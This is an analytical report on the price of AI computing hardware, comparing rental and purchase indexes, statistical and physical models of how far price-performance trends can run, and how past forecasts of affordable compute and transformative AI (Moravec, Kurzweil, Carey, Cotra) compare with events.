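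These prices are from different dates, which probably makes the H100 look cheaper than it was. Extra memory alone probably doesn't explain why an H200 cost more than twice as much as an H100, so H100 rents may have risen considerably after mid-October, or the indexes may cover very different deals. The August prices avoid this problem because both come from the same report. In August, the B200 cost about twice as much as the H100 and did 2.3 times as much 16-bit work, so it did slightly more work per dollar.

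The advantage is larger by purchase price, with a GB200 offering 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in Epoch AI's data. Owners of Blackwell chips were able to keep most of that gain by charging higher rents, because renters value these chips for more than 16-bit arithmetic. The B200 can hold larger models in memory and run them in 4 bits, and companies that serve models to customers will pay for that. A developer who trains in 16 bits has to outbid them without getting the same benefit. SemiAnalysis noted in the spring that H100s could still be the best value for training.

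A developer who can train in 4 bits gets 1.4 to 1.9 times as many operations per dollar from a B200 as from an H100 used in 8 bits at the completed-rental price. Nearly all of the improvement for renters since the H100 therefore depends on using a shorter number format.

### Why the indexes disagree

Advertised prices are usually higher than what customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised rental price of an H100 was $3.53, based on 36 listings by 34 providers, 29 percent above the index of completed rentals. That index gives more weight to larger deals, and large customers tend to negotiate discounts. EconoTimes cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different rentals and slightly different dates.

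Advertised prices also react late. A provider of on-demand GPUs usually changes its price only when too many GPUs are idle or all of them are in use, so in a shortage availability falls before prices rise. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one-year contract prices rose by 38 percent, and on-demand H100s sold out in February. SemiAnalysis's composite index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 throughout, so a forecaster who watched only that index would have missed the shortage.

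The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft (hyperscalers), generally charge more for GPU time than smaller companies that specialise in renting out GPUs (neoclouds). SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight in its composite index, which helps explain why the index was more than twice the contract price in late 2023. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* lists H100 and A100 indexes that cover neoclouds and hyperscalers.

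Indexes that combine several chips also depend on the rates used to convert one chip into another. The Shanghai Metals Market launched such an index for China in September 2026. It converts the H100, A100, H20, Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's RTX 4090 into a standard unit equal to one H100 (SMM 2026). This is closer to a price of computation than a rent per chip is, but an H20 would count as a small fraction of an H100 if the conversion rate were based on arithmetic speed, and as more than one H100 if it were based on memory. The index also includes value-added tax, so its level is not comparable with American prices.

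### Which price to use

Purchase prices are a better guide than rents to the long-run trend in hardware, because rents reflect market conditions as well as technical progress. A trend fitted to H100 contract prices from early 2023 to October 2025 would have shown the cost of computation falling by about 21 percent a year, even though the chip was the same and there was no technical progress. Over the next five months, prices regained half of what they had lost. Epoch AI's estimate is a good record of what the whole market bought, but it needs the correction for 4-bit speeds before it is applied to 16-bit training, and it should not be treated as the price any particular buyer paid.

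The date when a leading developer first crosses a threshold depends on the price it pays for compute. Leading developers buy chips, build their own or sign contracts for four or five years, so the cost of construction plus a moderate margin is a better starting point for estimating that price than any index of hourly rental prices. They also rent extra GPUs for shorter periods, but don't usually use them for their main training clusters.

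One-year contract prices or an index of completed rentals are the best basis for judging whether a smaller developer can afford a given run. At $2.74 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $190 million, assuming enough of them were available in one place. Small-cluster prices may understate the cost of such a large run. Spot and on-demand prices are useful mainly for costing short experiments and showing how tight the market is, provided that availability is reported alongside them.

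The price of using an AI model does not measure the cost of computing, although investors often read it that way. Better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins can all make tokens cheaper without lowering the price of a single operation. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026, as cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. In November, the average price fell 39 percent while GPU rents rose, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

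## Statistical and physical models of how far the trend can be projected

A trend line through past chip prices shows the average rate of improvement but not how long it will last. Chip data alone are little help in estimating that, since Nvidia's data-centre GPUs span only 12 generations. Researchers have therefore tested similar extrapolations on dozens of other technologies to see how large the errors usually are. Others have used physics to estimate how small, fast or efficient chips can become.

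### Does cost follow time or production?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for forecasting the cost of a technology. The two most important are

Moore's law: cost = B e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B x^(−w)

where t is time, x is cumulative production, and B, m and w are constants fitted to the data. This version of Moore's law applies to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplane manufacturing, implies that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

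The data cover 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar panels, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual figures for each. The researchers tested each formula by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual production did worse over short periods. Another, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

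The two laws perform similarly because production has usually grown exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law also predicts that cost falls exponentially with time, at the rate m = wg. Their predictions differ only when production growth changes, and the database had too few such cases to test them properly.

Hindcasts also favor Wright's law because they use actual production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Even with this advantage, Wright's law explains little more of the year-to-year variation in chip prices than Moore's law does. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) measured the variation that each law leaves unexplained. Its standard deviation, in units of the natural logarithm of cost, was 0.240 with Moore's law and 0.226 with Wright's for transistors, and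 0.383 and 0.380 for DRAM.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently shifts the path of future costs, whereas in an ordinary regression costs are expected to return to the trend line after a bad year.

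If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from τ future shocks, each with variance K². The second comes from uncertainty in the estimate of the yearly trend, μ. That estimate has variance K²/m, and its error accumulates over τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ². If K is also estimated from the same m changes, the expected squared error divided by the estimated K² is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

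Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. The model matched the errors well once it included this correlation. Using more years of data made forecasts more accurate, at least up to the 16 years they could test properly.

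These errors may still be too small for a technology that could stall. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of the original 66 technologies because they showed no significant improvement over their full records. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster with only part of a record wouldn't know which technologies to remove.

### From an error in price to an error in dates

Dividing the error in log cost by the yearly improvement turns it into years:

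error in date ≈ (K/|μ|) √(τ + τ²/m)

For example, Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, based on chips from 2010 to 2023. This gives a yearly improvement of ln 2 / 2.1 = 0.33 and m = 13. The value of K used here, 0.27, is illustrative and was not measured on AI chips. It comes from a line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across the technologies they studied, K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement. The line shows that technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable.

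At this rate, a tenfold fall in the cost of computation takes seven years. The standard deviation of the error in log cost is 0.27 × √(7 + 49/13), or about 0.89, which is a factor of 2.4 in cost. Dividing 0.89 by the annual fall in log cost, 0.33, gives an error of 2.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for other falls in cost. All errors are one standard deviation, so about a third of forecasts should miss by more.

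| Fall in cost | Expected wait in years | Error in cost | Error in date, years | Error in date with correlated shocks, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 2.1 | 1.5× | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| To a tenth | 7 | 2.4× | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| To a hundredth | 14 | 4.3× | 4.4 | 5.9 |

The result depends on the ratio of K to the yearly improvement, which is about 0.8 here. With the transistor ratio of about 0.5, the error for a tenfold fall would be 1.6 years instead of 2.7, and with DRAM's ratio it would be 2.8 years. The formula also treats early and late errors as equal, although late ones can be larger. If the true rate is twice the estimate, the tenfold fall comes three and a half years early, but if it is half the estimate, the fall comes seven years late.

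Published ranges for the doubling time can therefore make a forecast date look more certain than it is. Epoch AI's range of 1.6 to 2.9 years implies that the tenfold fall will take 5.3 to 9.6 years. The random walk gives a similar range, 4.3 to 9.7 years, but with only about a two-thirds chance of being right, even before allowing for correlated shocks.

Rents since 2023 provide a rough test. A forecaster who applied the 2.1-year doubling time in early 2023 would have expected a dollar of rent to buy 3.2 times as much computation by October 2026. For 16-bit work on H100s, it bought only about 10% more. With the illustrative K, the forecast missed by 1.9 standard deviations, or 1.5 with correlated shocks, which is unusual but not extreme. Purchase prices stayed closer to the forecast. The GB200 came about two years after the H100 and offered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar, compared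 with the 1.9 times implied by the trend.

The rental shortfall may be temporary. The random walk treats every shock as permanent, which is reasonable for the introduction of tensor cores but may not be for a shortage. If new supply brings rents back down, the model will have overstated the long-run error.

A leading developer's training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a price 2.4 times the forecast would delay the first crossing of a threshold by less than seven months if spending stayed the same.

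### What Wright's law predicts for the present build-out

Developers are adding computing capacity unusually fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Under Moore's law, this growth does not affect how fast costs fall. Wright's law predicts that costs will fall faster while production growth is accelerating, and more slowly once the build-out slows.

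The size of the effect depends on the exponent w. Lafond and colleagues estimate 0.849 for transistors and 0.680 for DRAM, so each doubling of cumulative production went with a cost reduction of 44 and 38 percent respectively. Applying these exponents to AI computing creates a feedback loop, because cheaper computation lets the same budget buy more of it, which counts as more production. Suppose spending grows at a logarithmic rate s and the price of computation falls at a rate p. Production then grows at s + p, and in the long run so does cumulative production. Wright's law gives

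p = w(s + p), and therefore p = ws / (1 − w)

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the value of OpenAI's computing hardware has grown about 2.2 times a year, which makes s about 0.79. If industry spending grew that fast, the DRAM exponent would imply that computation per dollar rises more than fivefold every year. Epoch AI's sales data show it rising only 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. An exponent of about 0.34, or a 21 percent cost reduction per doubling, would match that figure.

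One reason for the mismatch is that AI chips benefit from experience across the whole chip industry, so doubling the output of AI chips does not double the relevant experience. Another is that prices include Nvidia's margin, which can rise while manufacturing costs fall. The exponents may also overstate how much experience lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues note that lower prices increase demand, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production. Research spending and economies of scale can also lower costs, and some technologies improved quickly before anyone produced them in large numbers.

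Supply also takes time to respond. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, cites a study of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on region. When demand grows faster than factories can expand, prices rise, as memory prices did in 2026. Wright's law is therefore a reason to expect progress to speed up somewhat after a delay, but exponents from older chips are no basis for a numerical forecast.

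### When transistors stop shrinking

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when GPUs will run into physical limits, using a model that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features explained nearly all the growth in speed: the number of cores and the process size (the length in nanometres that manufacturers use to name a node).

The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. Process size stops shrinking before it reaches 0.7 nanometres, which the researchers describe as roughly the size of a silicon atom, and most probably at less than 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to perform well. The lowest number in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, or 2.4 million among GPUs used for machine learning.

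Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Progress ends between 2027 and 2035, with a top speed of 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second without tensor cores.

Recent chips are consistent with this forecast but are only a weak test of it. A Blackwell GPU of 2024 performs 0.9 × 10^14 ordinary 32-bit operations per second, just below the predicted plateau. If that figure stopped rising, the cause might be physical limits or Nvidia's preference for using chip area for tensor cores. The H100 already performed about 10^15 16-bit operations per second on its tensor cores in 2022, and Rubin performs four times as many, so the plateau does not limit AI training speed.

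Treating process size as a physical length is also questionable. The researchers found that it had closely followed the smallest dimension of a transistor, although they had few data on modern transistor designs. But the H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 10,000 square nanometres each, which implies a spacing of about 100 nanometres. An industry roadmap from 2022 put the distance between neighbouring transistor gates at 48 nanometres for the 3-nanometre node and projected that it would shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If both dimensions shrank in that proportion, density would rise by 60 percent, whereas a literal reduction from 3 nanometres to 0.7 would raise it 18-fold.

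The model may therefore overestimate how quickly transistors will shrink, since it extrapolates from the past pace. It may also underestimate gains from other sources, because it leaves out chips with stacked layers of transistors and designs with simpler cores than any in the data. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not model heat separately.

*Predicting GPU Performance* seems to contain an error in its estimate of price-performance at the limit. It gives 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and a three-year life, but that is how many operations one such GPU would perform in three years, before dividing by its price. A GPU that costs $1,000 would perform 10^19 to 10^20 operations per dollar. In the paper's online discussion, the researchers said they had originally wanted to forecast price-performance but found future prices too hard to estimate.

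### The energy needed for each operation

Energy efficiency sets a different limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, studied CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They write the energy of one operation as

E = Q N + C L N V²

where N is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy lost in each switch, C is the capacitance of the wiring per metre, L is the length of wire charged for each switch, and V is the voltage. The first term is the energy used by the transistors and the second is the energy used by the wires between them.

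Thermodynamics sets a minimum for Q. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. A transistor that stores bits reliably needs at least ten times as much. To estimate N, the researchers started from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. They allowed for up to 3,000 switches because real chips also need control circuits. They estimate the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would.

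Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for all the quantities and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, and divided by 16. That gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could plausibly be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

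Chips from 2025 are still far below this limit. Nvidia's B300 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 1,100 watts, or 2.3 × 10^12 per joule, so the limit allows a further 130-fold improvement. For 4-bit arithmetic it allows about 340-fold, because the B300 is only six times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while the square rule would suggest 16 times.

The date when chips reach the limit depends heavily on how fast their efficiency improves. If efficiency kept growing 55 percent a year, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's fastest chips, chips would reach the limit in 2034, 12 years after the H100. But 16-bit efficiency rose only about 60 percent in the three years from the H100 to the B300. At that pace, the limit is about 30 years away.

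Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of compute. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $30,000 for the chip. If chips became free, the total cost would therefore fall only about elevenfold, and any further saving would have to come from more efficient chips or cheaper power. H100s running at full speed use about $2 million of electricity to perform 10^26 16-bit operations. Chips at the central estimate of the efficiency limit would use about $10,000.

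The limit applies only to chips that work broadly like today's. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue circuits, optical connections, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computing, which recovers some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. Any of these could raise the limit if engineers made it practical on a large scale.

### The hardware ceiling in GATE

GATE uses this energy limit to set a ceiling on price-performance. It starts from an H100, which provides about 10^18 operations per year for each dollar it costs. The ceiling is 10^23, a hundred thousand times as high, and users can set it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25.

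To derive the ceiling, Epoch AI assumed that electricity will fall from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules. At 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, that energy is enough for roughly 10^24 operations. Spreading them over a ten-year hardware life gives 10^23 operations per year.

The comparison with the H100 overstates the possible improvement because it counts 4-bit operations for the ceiling and 16-bit operations for the starting point. Using one format for both reduces the improvement from about a hundred-thousandfold to about ten-thousandfold. With 16-bit operations, the ceiling is about 10^22 operations per year per dollar. If 4-bit operations are used instead, a $40,000 B200 provides about 8 × 10^18 per year per dollar, and the original ceiling is about 13,000 times as high.

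Assuming cheap electricity raises that figure by a factor of ten. At today's price of 10 cents, the 16-bit ceiling is only about 10^21, the bottom of GATE's range. Epoch AI also cautions that something else may stop progress before chips reach the energy limit. For example, the calculation has no separate term for the cost of making a chip, which might stop falling much earlier.

Even the lowest ceiling is too distant to affect forecasts for the next decade. If price-performance grows 30 percent a year, a thousandfold improvement takes 26 years and a ten-thousandfold improvement takes 35. A slowdown before then would more likely come from rising costs or a shortage of new ideas.

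GATE allows for the second of these by making progress depend on research spending:

growth rate = θ × H^(−0.077) × R^0.14

where H is price-performance, R is yearly spending on hardware research and θ is a constant. The negative exponent on H means that progress gets harder as chips improve. To keep growth constant while price-performance rises tenfold, research spending has to rise about 3.5-fold. The small exponent on R means that extra money has a limited effect, so the model predicts a much weaker response to the build-out than Wright's law does. Starting from GATE's initial growth rate of 27.5 percent a year, a tenfold increase in research spending would raise it to only 38 percent.

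## Long-range forecasts of affordable compute, checked against events

Since the 1980s, forecasters have extended computing trends to estimate when a computer would match the human brain, or when AI training would become too expensive to continue. Several of those dates have passed. The forecasts depend on up to three inputs: the price of computation, how much money people will spend on it, and how much computation is used or needed. A forecast can be right about one input and badly wrong about another.

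### A brain's worth of computation for $1,000

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

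Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and he estimated that it was doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s.

He was roughly right about the price. If one instruction counts as one operation, a B200 at $40,000 provides 10^14 16-bit operations per second for about $1,800, close to the $2,000 or so that $1,000 in 1998 is worth today. The $1,800 covers only the chip, and that price arrived a few years later than his graph implied. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, read the graph as reaching the target around 2020 and found that computation in 2015 already cost about three times as much as the graph showed.

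Counting tensor-core speed is consistent with Moravec's method. He rated the chess computer Deep Blue at 3 trillion instructions per second because of its specialised chips, although its general-purpose speed was 1 billion.

Memory fell much further behind. Moravec expected a brain-scale computer to need 10^14 bytes of memory, assuming that memory and speed would keep growing in proportion. An H100 performs ten times as many operations per second as he estimated for the brain, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so reaching 10^14 bytes would take 1,250 H100s.

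Moravec also underestimated how much computation training would take. He expected developers to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, but at 10^17 operations per second, such a supercomputer would need about 146 years to complete the training run for xAI's Grok-3. *Moore's Law*, a wiki page that quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that he did not realise how much more computation it takes to train a program than to run it, but he did expect a large difference.

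Ray Kurzweil set a harder target. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. He had fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers on which the growth rate itself keeps rising:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. On this curve, S doubled every 14 months in 2005 and every 11 months by 2023. The chip studies instead found doubling times of about two years or more, with no sign of acceleration.

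The next table shows what a B200 buyer would pay to match each estimate of the brain's computing power. The third estimate is the median of those AI Impacts collected, which ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Cost in 16-bit | Cost in 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,800 | $440 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $180,000 | $44,000 |
| AI Impacts median | 10^18 | $18 million | $4.4 million |

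After inflation, the computing power Kurzweil targeted still costs about 105 times his forecast price in 16-bit arithmetic and 26 times in 4-bit. If computation per dollar grows 30 percent a year, closing the 16-bit gap would take another 18 years. The gap is only partly due to his estimate of the brain's computing power being higher than Moravec's. His price forecast was also too optimistic even for Moravec's estimate of 10^14, which his curve reached for $1,000 around 2017, when that much computation on a V100 cost about $9,200.

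Neither price forecast establishes how much computation human-level AI needs. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that Kurzweil himself called hardware "necessary but not sufficient".

### When would training become unaffordable?

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* describes this growth as extremely rapid. Hardware prices were falling far more slowly, so the cost of the largest runs would have to rise steeply for the trend to continue.

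Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the AI compute trend could last. He put the cost of the largest experiment at the time, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. He estimated that a private company could spend perhaps $20 billion at most on one experiment, close to the annual research budgets of Amazon and Google. For the United States government, he assumed a limit of $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP.

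The time until costs reach a limit B is

T = ln(B/C₀) / (g − h)

where C₀ is the cost today, g is the logarithmic growth rate of compute and h is that of computation per dollar. Carey assumed that computation would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that private companies could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for five or six. Counted from AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017, the private limit falls in 2021 or 2022.

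(His footnotes contain a small slip. A tenfold increase in compute took 0.97 years, but he entered this as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. The correct range for private companies is 3.5 to 4.2 years.)

No company had spent close to $20 billion on a training run by then, because compute grew much more slowly. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 2,900 times as much compute as Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, which means compute grew about threefold a year. If it had kept doubling every 3.5 months, the largest run would have used about 13,000 times as much compute as Grok-3.

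Carey's hardware assumption was sound, because growth of 30 to 41 percent a year makes computation ten times cheaper in 7 to 9 years, well within his range. The table shows how many years it would take to go from $10 million to $20 billion at different rates of growth in compute.

| Growth in compute per year | Computation ten times cheaper every 12 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 times (doubling every 3.5 months) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
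| 5 times (frontier language models since 2020) | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 times (AlphaGo Zero to Grok-3) | 8.4 | 14.5 |

At the growth rate Carey used, hardware prices hardly mattered, since even the most favourable assumption about them added only nine months. At threefold growth, the same assumption adds about six years. A forecaster who overestimates compute growth will therefore also underestimate how much hardware prices matter.

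Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser calculated when a single training run would cost as much as US GDP in *AI and Compute* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They projected June 2026 if prices stayed the same, November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and May 2027 if it doubled every two.

The first two dates have passed, but the largest known training runs cost less than a ten-thousandth of GDP. The hardware assumption moved the date by only 11 months, so it did not cause the error here either. The delays imply that the calculation starts around the end of 2020. From the same starting point, fivefold annual growth in compute would have put the dates at roughly 2029 if prices stayed constant and 2031 if compute per dollar doubled every two years.

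Lohn and Musser found that the supply of chips would run out even earlier. By the end of 2025, one model on the trend line would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years. Even if the supply was ten times their estimate, the trend would have reached that point by December 2026.

Both papers used these dates to argue, correctly, that the trend could not last. Lohn and Musser already suspected in 2022 that it had slowed, because GPT-3 had fallen below the line and a planned trillion-parameter model would have been a year behind the trend. They were less successful in predicting that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage". Grok-3 used about 1,500 times as much compute as GPT-3, which was released less than five years earlier.

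Carey also used the trend to predict when the largest experiments would pass 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed to simulate a brain at 10^18 operations per second for the 18 years of a human childhood. He expected this within 3.5 years if the trend continued. Nearly seven years passed before Grok-3 reached about 80 percent of that amount. Because compute was still growing exponentially, an error of several thousandfold in projected compute meant a delay of only a few years for this milestone.

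### How fast training costs really rose

In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, Ben Cottier measured the growth in cost by combining the compute used in training runs from 2009 to 2022 with the trend in GPU price-performance. The cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 3.1 a year (0.49 orders of magnitude), with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 3.6. Carey's assumptions had implied a factor of about 6 to 9 a year.

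Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train, according to a comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), an update of an AI forecasting model. Grok-3's compute would have cost about $640 million at late-2024 contract rents and 40 percent utilisation. Both estimates cover only the final training run. According to the same comment, OpenAI spent a total of $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on experiments, other models and serving customers.

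If the cost of the largest training run kept growing at Cottier's rates, 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, from $400 million for GPT-4.5, it would reach about $2 billion to $4 billion at the end of 2026. It would pass $233 billion, 1 percent of American GDP in 2021, between 2030 and 2032. The lower estimate for 2026 may be closer, because an Epoch AI researcher expected growth in training compute to slow as data centres took longer to build.

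### Cotra's model of transformative AI

The most influential forecast built on hardware prices is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the grant maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her model compares the compute needed to train such a system with the compute a developer could afford:

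effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

The last factor is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. To estimate the compute needed, Cotra used six "anchors", ranging from the computation a brain performs in one lifetime to that performed by all nervous systems during evolution. She weighted the anchors and calculated the probability that the required compute would be affordable by a given year.

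Cotra started from an estimate of 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. She expected this to double every 2.5 years, somewhat faster than in the previous decade, partly because designers could still specialise chips for AI. She thought that specialisation would bring a one-time gain of about sixfold. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, then level off at 1 percent of GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years. From these inputs she estimated a 46 percent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

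In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) about similar quantities. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's. The table adds the outcomes so far. The XPT column gives the median forecast of about 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | XPT, 2022 | Outcome |
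|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 6 × 10^17 (rented) to 3.6 × 10^18 (bought, peak speed) |
| Years for price to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Cost of largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $400–640 million in early 2025 |
| Years for spending to double | 2 (2025–2040) | 8.4 (2024–2050) | 0.6 to 0.8 up to 2025 |
| Years for algorithms to halve compute | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 (image classification) | About 0.6 |

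The range for FLOP per dollar depends on what the price includes. Cotra based her figure on rent and assumed a training run achieves a third of peak speed. On that basis, one-year H100 contracts at the end of 2024 provided about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so her forecast was too pessimistic by a factor of only 1.5. The higher figure is an H100's peak output over three years divided by its $26,000 price, without accounting for servers, electricity or idle time.

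In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra decided that her starting estimate of computation per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. Nvidia's A100 offered about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the V100 she had used, large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the public rental price, and utilisation had risen by 50%. She did not change her assumed rate of improvement. Her revised figure for 2025, 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, is close to the H100's peak output per dollar of purchase price, but too high for a developer who rents at market prices.

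Correcting the tenfold error in the starting point brings the forecast date forward by less than three years, because on Cotra's assumptions effective compute grows by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 a year until 2040. Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, and the most important reason was that she lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of AI research, which would then speed up everything else.

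Her spending forecast also held up. For the largest training run by 2025, she had given $300 million as a conservative figure and $1 billion as her best guess, and the cost estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 fall between the two. In 2022 she had become less confident of a billion-dollar run after technology shares fell.

Cotra's errors in price and spending partly cancelled out. A billion dollars at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok-3. The total alone therefore makes her forecast look more precise than it was.

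### Why the dates moved so much

The forecasts underestimated algorithmic progress more than any other trend. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, compares them with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, while Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected 3.6 times. They had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but efficiency tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, this explains about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth. The rest came from compute itself, including longer training runs, which the model did not include.

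Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly, and she warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. According to the retrospective, progress is much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, nearly solved ones.

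*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reports the effects of two changes to Davidson's model separately. The model originally predicted that AI could automate the whole economy around 2040. Using Epoch AI's faster trends in compute and algorithms moved the date to late 2034. Keeping the old trends but lowering the estimate of the effective compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP moved it to 2032. The lower estimate rests on the author's judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which is much harder to check than a chip price.

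Hardware matters more to Cotra's later dates than to her earlier ones. Up to 2025, growth in effective compute came mostly from increased spending. Once spending reaches 1 percent of GDP, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and further growth in effective compute has to come from chips and algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist's objection that her model depended largely on Moore's law continuing is therefore weak for the period up to 2025 but stronger for later dates. Over 30 years, doubling every 2.5 years multiplies computation per dollar by about 4,100, compared with about 160 for the 4.1-year doubling that the XPT forecasters expected.

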